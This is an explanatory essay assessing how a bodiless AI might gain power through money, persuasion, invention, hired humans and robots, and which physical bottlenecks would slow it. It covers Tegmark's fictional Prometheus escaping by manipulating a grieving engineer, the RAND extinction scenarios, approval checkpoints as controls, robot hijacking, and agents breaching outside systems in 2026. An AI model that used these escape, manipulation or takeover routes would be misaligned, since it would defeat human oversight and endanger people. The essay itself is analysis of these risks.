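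Many people now let an AI act in their name by giving it access to their accounts. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through any accounts the user connects, without waiting for an instruction each time. To a shop, an order from such an agent looks like one from an ordinary customer with a working credit card. The agent doesn't need legal standing of its own when its user's is enough, though the user can cancel the card.

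Persuasion could get an AI things it can't buy. Bengio and colleagues cite tests from 2024 in which the language model GPT-4 was at least as persuasive as people. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported much larger experiments, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a short conversation, and the researchers compared them with people whom no model had tried to persuade. The models moved opinion by about 9 points in the average set-up and about 16 in the most persuasive one. The methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

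Sixteen points is a large shift for one conversation, but the participants had agreed to take part in a study and risked nothing by moving a slider. Tegmark's claim is about a different kind of task, such as getting a minister to act against their own interests. Bengio and colleagues also think that trying is risky for the AI, because a person who isn't persuaded has learned part of the plan. They suggest that it could lower the risk by building trust first, or by nudging someone who is already choosing between two options. Nobody knows how much more persuasive a superintelligence would be than the best human persuaders.

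AI has come furthest on the route of inventing, at least when the invention is a proof. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, which was enough for a gold medal. AI has since solved open research problems. Tegmark was speculating when he wrote in 2017 that an AI might invent faster than human researchers, but this has begun to happen in mathematics.

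These results needed no laboratory, because a proof is finished once somebody has written it down and checked it. Some discoveries of this kind are of little use to whoever has them. In 2025, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. The well-known method from 1969 takes 49, so the new one saves about 2 percent of the multiplications for one pair of tables.

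In several incidents in 2026, AI agents entered outside computer systems, including an Australian Medicare data portal, without permission.

### The Omega Team

Tegmark combines these routes in the opening story of *Life 3.0*. A secret group inside a technology company, the Omega Team, builds an AI called Prometheus that is very good at designing better AI. Once Prometheus has improved itself, it earns money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small online tasks. This reverses the arrangement on RentAHuman, where AIs hire people. The Omegas spend the income on more computing power. Prometheus then makes animated films and series, which the Omegas sell online through a media company.

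The Omegas then use the profits to set up companies around the world. The companies hire engineers to build new products that Prometheus designs, so Prometheus does no physical work itself. The engineers have ordinary contracts and don't know that an AI is behind their work. Later the team buys influence through news channels and political campaigns, until an alliance the team controls runs the planet.

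Tegmark's story illustrates well how a mind without a body could get factories built, and parts of it look less fanciful than they did in 2017. An AI agent has since hired a barista by phone, and workers on RentAHuman can't tell who is employing them. But each step in the story succeeds because Tegmark wrote it that way. His fictional AI, Prometheus, doubles its money in hours, whereas Luna, a real agent, was losing its $100,000 on a shop without customers.

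The larger difficulty is that Prometheus has willing human owners, the Omegas. They register the companies, open the accounts and sign the leases, so Prometheus never needs the authority to do so itself. For most of the story it doesn't even have an internet connection, because the Omegas fear it will escape. The story is about a small group of people who take over the world with the help of an AI. It supports the claim that people will build things for a mind they have never met, but it doesn't show that a misaligned AI could get them to do so against its owners' wishes.

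In his fourth chapter, Tegmark imagines Prometheus turning on the Omegas. In one version, it picks out a team member who has recently lost his wife, imitates her on the screen, and persuades him to bring in her old laptop, which it uses to escape. The escape requires only one physical act by one person, whom Prometheus doesn't pay.

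## What physical bottlenecks prevent or delay

Some physical tasks that a bodiless AI might want done, such as carrying an old laptop into a room, take a few minutes. Many others take much longer, however clever the AI is and however many people it has hired. Cells in a dish grow at their own pace, a data centre stops when it loses power, and a factory has to be built before it can make anything. These are physical bottlenecks, which better thinking alone can't skip. Some would stop a misaligned AI and others would only slow it down, and critics of Tegmark's view don't always distinguish the two.

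### Experiments take time

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks that people who expect sudden leaps from a superintelligence confuse intelligence with work. In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, he criticizes a scenario in which a new AI takes only hours to work out how proteins fold, emails orders to several laboratories, and two days later receives the parts of a tiny machine that can build better machines. Kelly answers that nobody can learn how a cell ages just by reading everything ever written about cells. Somebody has to do experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. He adds that even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

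An AI can replace some experiments with computation, provided that people have already done enough others. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can now predict the shapes of most proteins quickly, with no new experiment for each one, but it learned to do so from more than a hundred thousand structures that people had worked out in laboratories over decades.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turns Kelly's complaint into a mathematical model. Hendrik Luuk works in research at the drug company Pfizer, so he knows about slow experiments. His model describes a searcher who has a pool of ideas to test. A share *r* of the ideas is productive. With probability *b*, which stands for skill, the searcher picks the best productive idea. Otherwise the searcher picks at random and finds a productive idea with probability *r*. The chance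 of picking a productive idea at each step is therefore

*b* + (1 − *b*)*r*

Each test takes the same time for every searcher, so two searchers' relative speed is the ratio of their chances of success per test. Suppose that the share of productive ideas, *r*, is 0.1. A skilled searcher with *b* = 0.9 has a chance of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and an ordinary one with *b* = 0.1 has a chance of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the skilled searcher is about 4.8 times as fast. If every idea were productive, skill would make no difference. As *r* approaches zero, random picks almost never succeed, and the ratio approaches its upper limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

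Luuk then simulated searches through 1,000 ideas, of which 100 were real and 900 useless. Some of the real ideas became testable only after others had succeeded, and the searchers began with a tenth of the real ideas already confirmed. Each test took 1 unit of time in a digital domain and 100 in a physical one. In some runs, ten of the ideas on which most others depend also needed approval, which made testing them 20 times slower in the digital domain and 5 times slower in the physical one. The table gives the average time each searcher needed to make every available gain.

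| Setting | Ordinary (*b* = 0.1) | Skilled (*b* = 0.9) | Perfect (*b* = 1) | Speed-up, skilled over ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Even a searcher who always chooses perfectly needs 902 units of time in the physical domain, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Luuk calls this a hard floor on progress, though most of the gap comes from his decision to make physical tests a hundred times slower than digital ones. In both domains the perfect searcher needs about nine tests. If a physical test took a week, the skilled searcher would finish in about ten weeks and the ordinary one in about twenty months. Ten weeks is too slow for the scenario Kelly attacks, but still very fast for a research programme.

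Luuk concludes that approvals slow down superintelligent searchers disproportionately. In the digital domain, they make the skilled searcher almost five times slower and the ordinary one only 1.6 times slower. The skilled searcher still loses less time, 41 units against 56, so the approvals shrink its relative lead without reversing it. Nobody in the simulation can bribe or trick whoever gives the approval. Luuk answers that a well-designed system requires several independent people or a physical key, so fooling one employee isn't enough. This seems right where such systems exist, but he admits that companies have commercial reasons to remove the delays.

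### What the model leaves out

Luuk calls the assumption that intelligence can't shorten a test "the model's strongest structural commitment". A very intelligent experimenter might build a better instrument, or design one experiment that settles fifty questions. Luuk replies that a new method also needs testing, which takes time. But he grants that once an instrument works, later tests could go much faster, and that his simulation can't capture this.

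The searchers also run one test at a time, whereas a real laboratory can run thousands of samples in parallel. Luuk correctly points out that parallel testing doesn't shorten any single experiment, doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last, and requires money and permissions. It could still make a large difference. If the nine or so useful ideas didn't depend on one another, the perfect searcher could test them all together in 100 units.

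Simulations can also replace some tests, although, as The Technium notes, somebody still has to check them against the real process, at the speed that process runs. Automated laboratories, in which software chooses and runs the experiments, would at least remove the wait for human staff. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to the end of August and found that such laboratories work within limits, but that nobody has shown they can run reliably without supervision in open-ended conditions.

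The model explains well why intelligence can't speed up science without limit, but not where the limit is. The ceiling of 9 assumes the ordinary searcher has a skill of 0.1, and nobody has measured the skill of human scientists on this scale. When Luuk tried a weaker searcher with *b* = 0.009, the ceiling rose to 100, and the skilled searcher was about 55 times as fast in the simulation. The model also assumes that thinking takes no time, so an AI gains nothing in it by doing a month of planning in a minute.

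Luuk makes two large exceptions. In purely digital work, such as moving money or breaking into computers, tests are quick, so the whole search can be quick too. And if a dangerous system already exists behind weak safeguards, an AI only needs to get access to it and doesn't have to invent anything. He argues that this makes restricting what AI systems can reach more important than limiting their intelligence, and he recommends adding physical steps, such as keys, to digital systems.

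Slow experiments therefore hold back two of the four routes that Tegmark lists, the weapons and much of the inventing, but hardly affect trading or persuasion. Luuk also argues only against a catastrophe that unfolds within minutes or at most a couple of weeks, while Tegmark's internet argument has no deadline. Luuk expects major breakthroughs to take months to years.

### Power, chips and repairs

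As long as people supply an AI's electricity and chips and repair its computers, an AI that killed everyone would soon shut itself down.

Three researchers at RAND, an American organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, took this problem seriously in a 2025 study. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon asked whether an AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. Vermeer tells the story in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They began as sceptics, with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They then tried to prove themselves wrong with three scenarios:

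- **Nuclear war.** The researchers think that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.
- **Pandemics.** They found this a plausible route to extinction, but a hard one. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI would also have to reach the communities that cut themselves off.
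- **Climate change.** Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, since people could move towards the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to get industry to produce a few hundred megatons of them without international monitors stopping it.

The researchers concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep operating without people. They judged extinction very hard to cause, and impossible to cause by accident in the ways they studied, but they couldn't rule it out. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

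The RAND team's findings are reassuring about extinction but much less so about other harms. Tegmark's internet argument is only that an AI could cause us trouble, and a nuclear war that left a few million survivors would be far worse than that. The RAND team deliberately excluded the collapse of society as too small an outcome for its question, so its findings can't be used to show that a bodiless AI would be harmless.

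The fourth requirement also matters less to an AI that wants control than to one that wants everybody dead. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to the study, argues that an AI that had gained control could take as long as it liked. It could keep people working and order some of them to make weapons for use against the rest. The reply assumes the AI has already gained control, which is the hard part. But it is right that needing people does not mean being at their mercy. British officials in India depended on Indian soldiers, clerks and farmers, yet ruled them for generations. That dependence gave Indians leverage, but they had to organise before they could use it.

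### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that greater intelligence would give an AI control at all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but through people and institutions. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a later essay on the dispute, traces the main disagreement to whether capability leads to power. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable AI will be more powerful, while Narayanan and Kapoor think this depends on what institutions, incentives and rules allow.

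They restated their case in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also argue that humans owe their abilities to tools rather than biology, and that AI is one of those tools, so better AI makes people more capable too. They predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, which contradicts Tegmark's claim about manipulating political leaders.

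The history of tiger hunting fits this view quite well, since the rifles and rewards were external to the hunters' minds. But Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits on AI are "(and should be)" external, and they describe their position as much as a prescription as a prediction. Such limits last only as long as people keep them in place, and connecting an AI agent to a credit card removes one.

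Slow adoption of AI by institutions doesn't limit how fast an AI could act on its own. A hospital may take twenty years to trust a program with its patients, but that doesn't slow down a program that orders chemicals with stolen money. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects superintelligence soon, also disputes the claims that adoption will be slow and that AI progress has strict speed limits.

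### Robots that build robots

If power requires machines and materials, an AI might try to acquire them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, divides this process into stages. In the first, AI directs human labour. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them continuously. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that physical output could grow about tenfold in this stage, because workers would become about twice as productive, firms would be run about three times as well, and about twice as many people would do manual work. The estimate assumes that AI is a superb manager, and the results from the café in Stockholm don't yet support that assumption.

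Robots would then take over physical work, including building more robots. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that this feedback loop would at first double the number of robots about once a year. The most recent doubling took six years. One of their calculations starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about half the value of its own buildings and machines. At that rate, a fully automated industry could reproduce itself in about two years, and they expect AI management to cut this to a year or less. In the last stage, extremely small machines would build things, and doublings might take only days or weeks. The evidence is that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, so it's best to treat this as a guess about what physics permits.

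Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from government data on what 402 American industries buy from one another. An economy in which robots did all the work could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hadshar and Davidson thank Binder for suggesting one of their methods. Growth would be slower from today's starting point because the economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Binder calculates that total production would take several years to double, and electricity generation about four.

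Robot production is starting from a low level. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but most of these robots can't do much useful work, and people buy them mainly for research or marketing. Factories also made about 570,000 robot arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners.

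Making many more humanoids would require new factories, which take six to nine months to build in China at best and usually more than two years in the West. The scarcest parts are the precision gears between a robot's motors and its joints. The current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand exploded at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. They assume that ordinary managers and engineers run the expansion. A superintelligence might expand production faster, but it would still have to wait for more gears to be made.

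An AI might not need to build any robots if it could take over those that people had already bought. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Hijacked cars could block motorways, for example. The researchers worry most about robots that can move freely, handle objects skilfully and run powerful AI on board, and they recommend building specialised robots instead. Few robots have all three abilities today, so the danger will depend on what people buy over the next several years. If homes and warehouses fill up with capable humanoids, manufacturing will be much less of a bottleneck for a hostile AI.

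In an October 2026 interview with the physicist Brian Keating, which InternetUA reported, Tegmark described superintelligence as a new species because it could preserve its complexity and make copies of itself. Robots smarter and stronger than people could clear land, build factories and produce more robots. He imagined them deciding to cover California with data centres and treating people who defended their homes as an obstacle.

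Even without robots, an AI could cause trouble and perhaps gain a good deal of control while people still ran its power stations. But to replace those people, it would need machines that can do their physical work, and on current estimates, building enough of them would take years.
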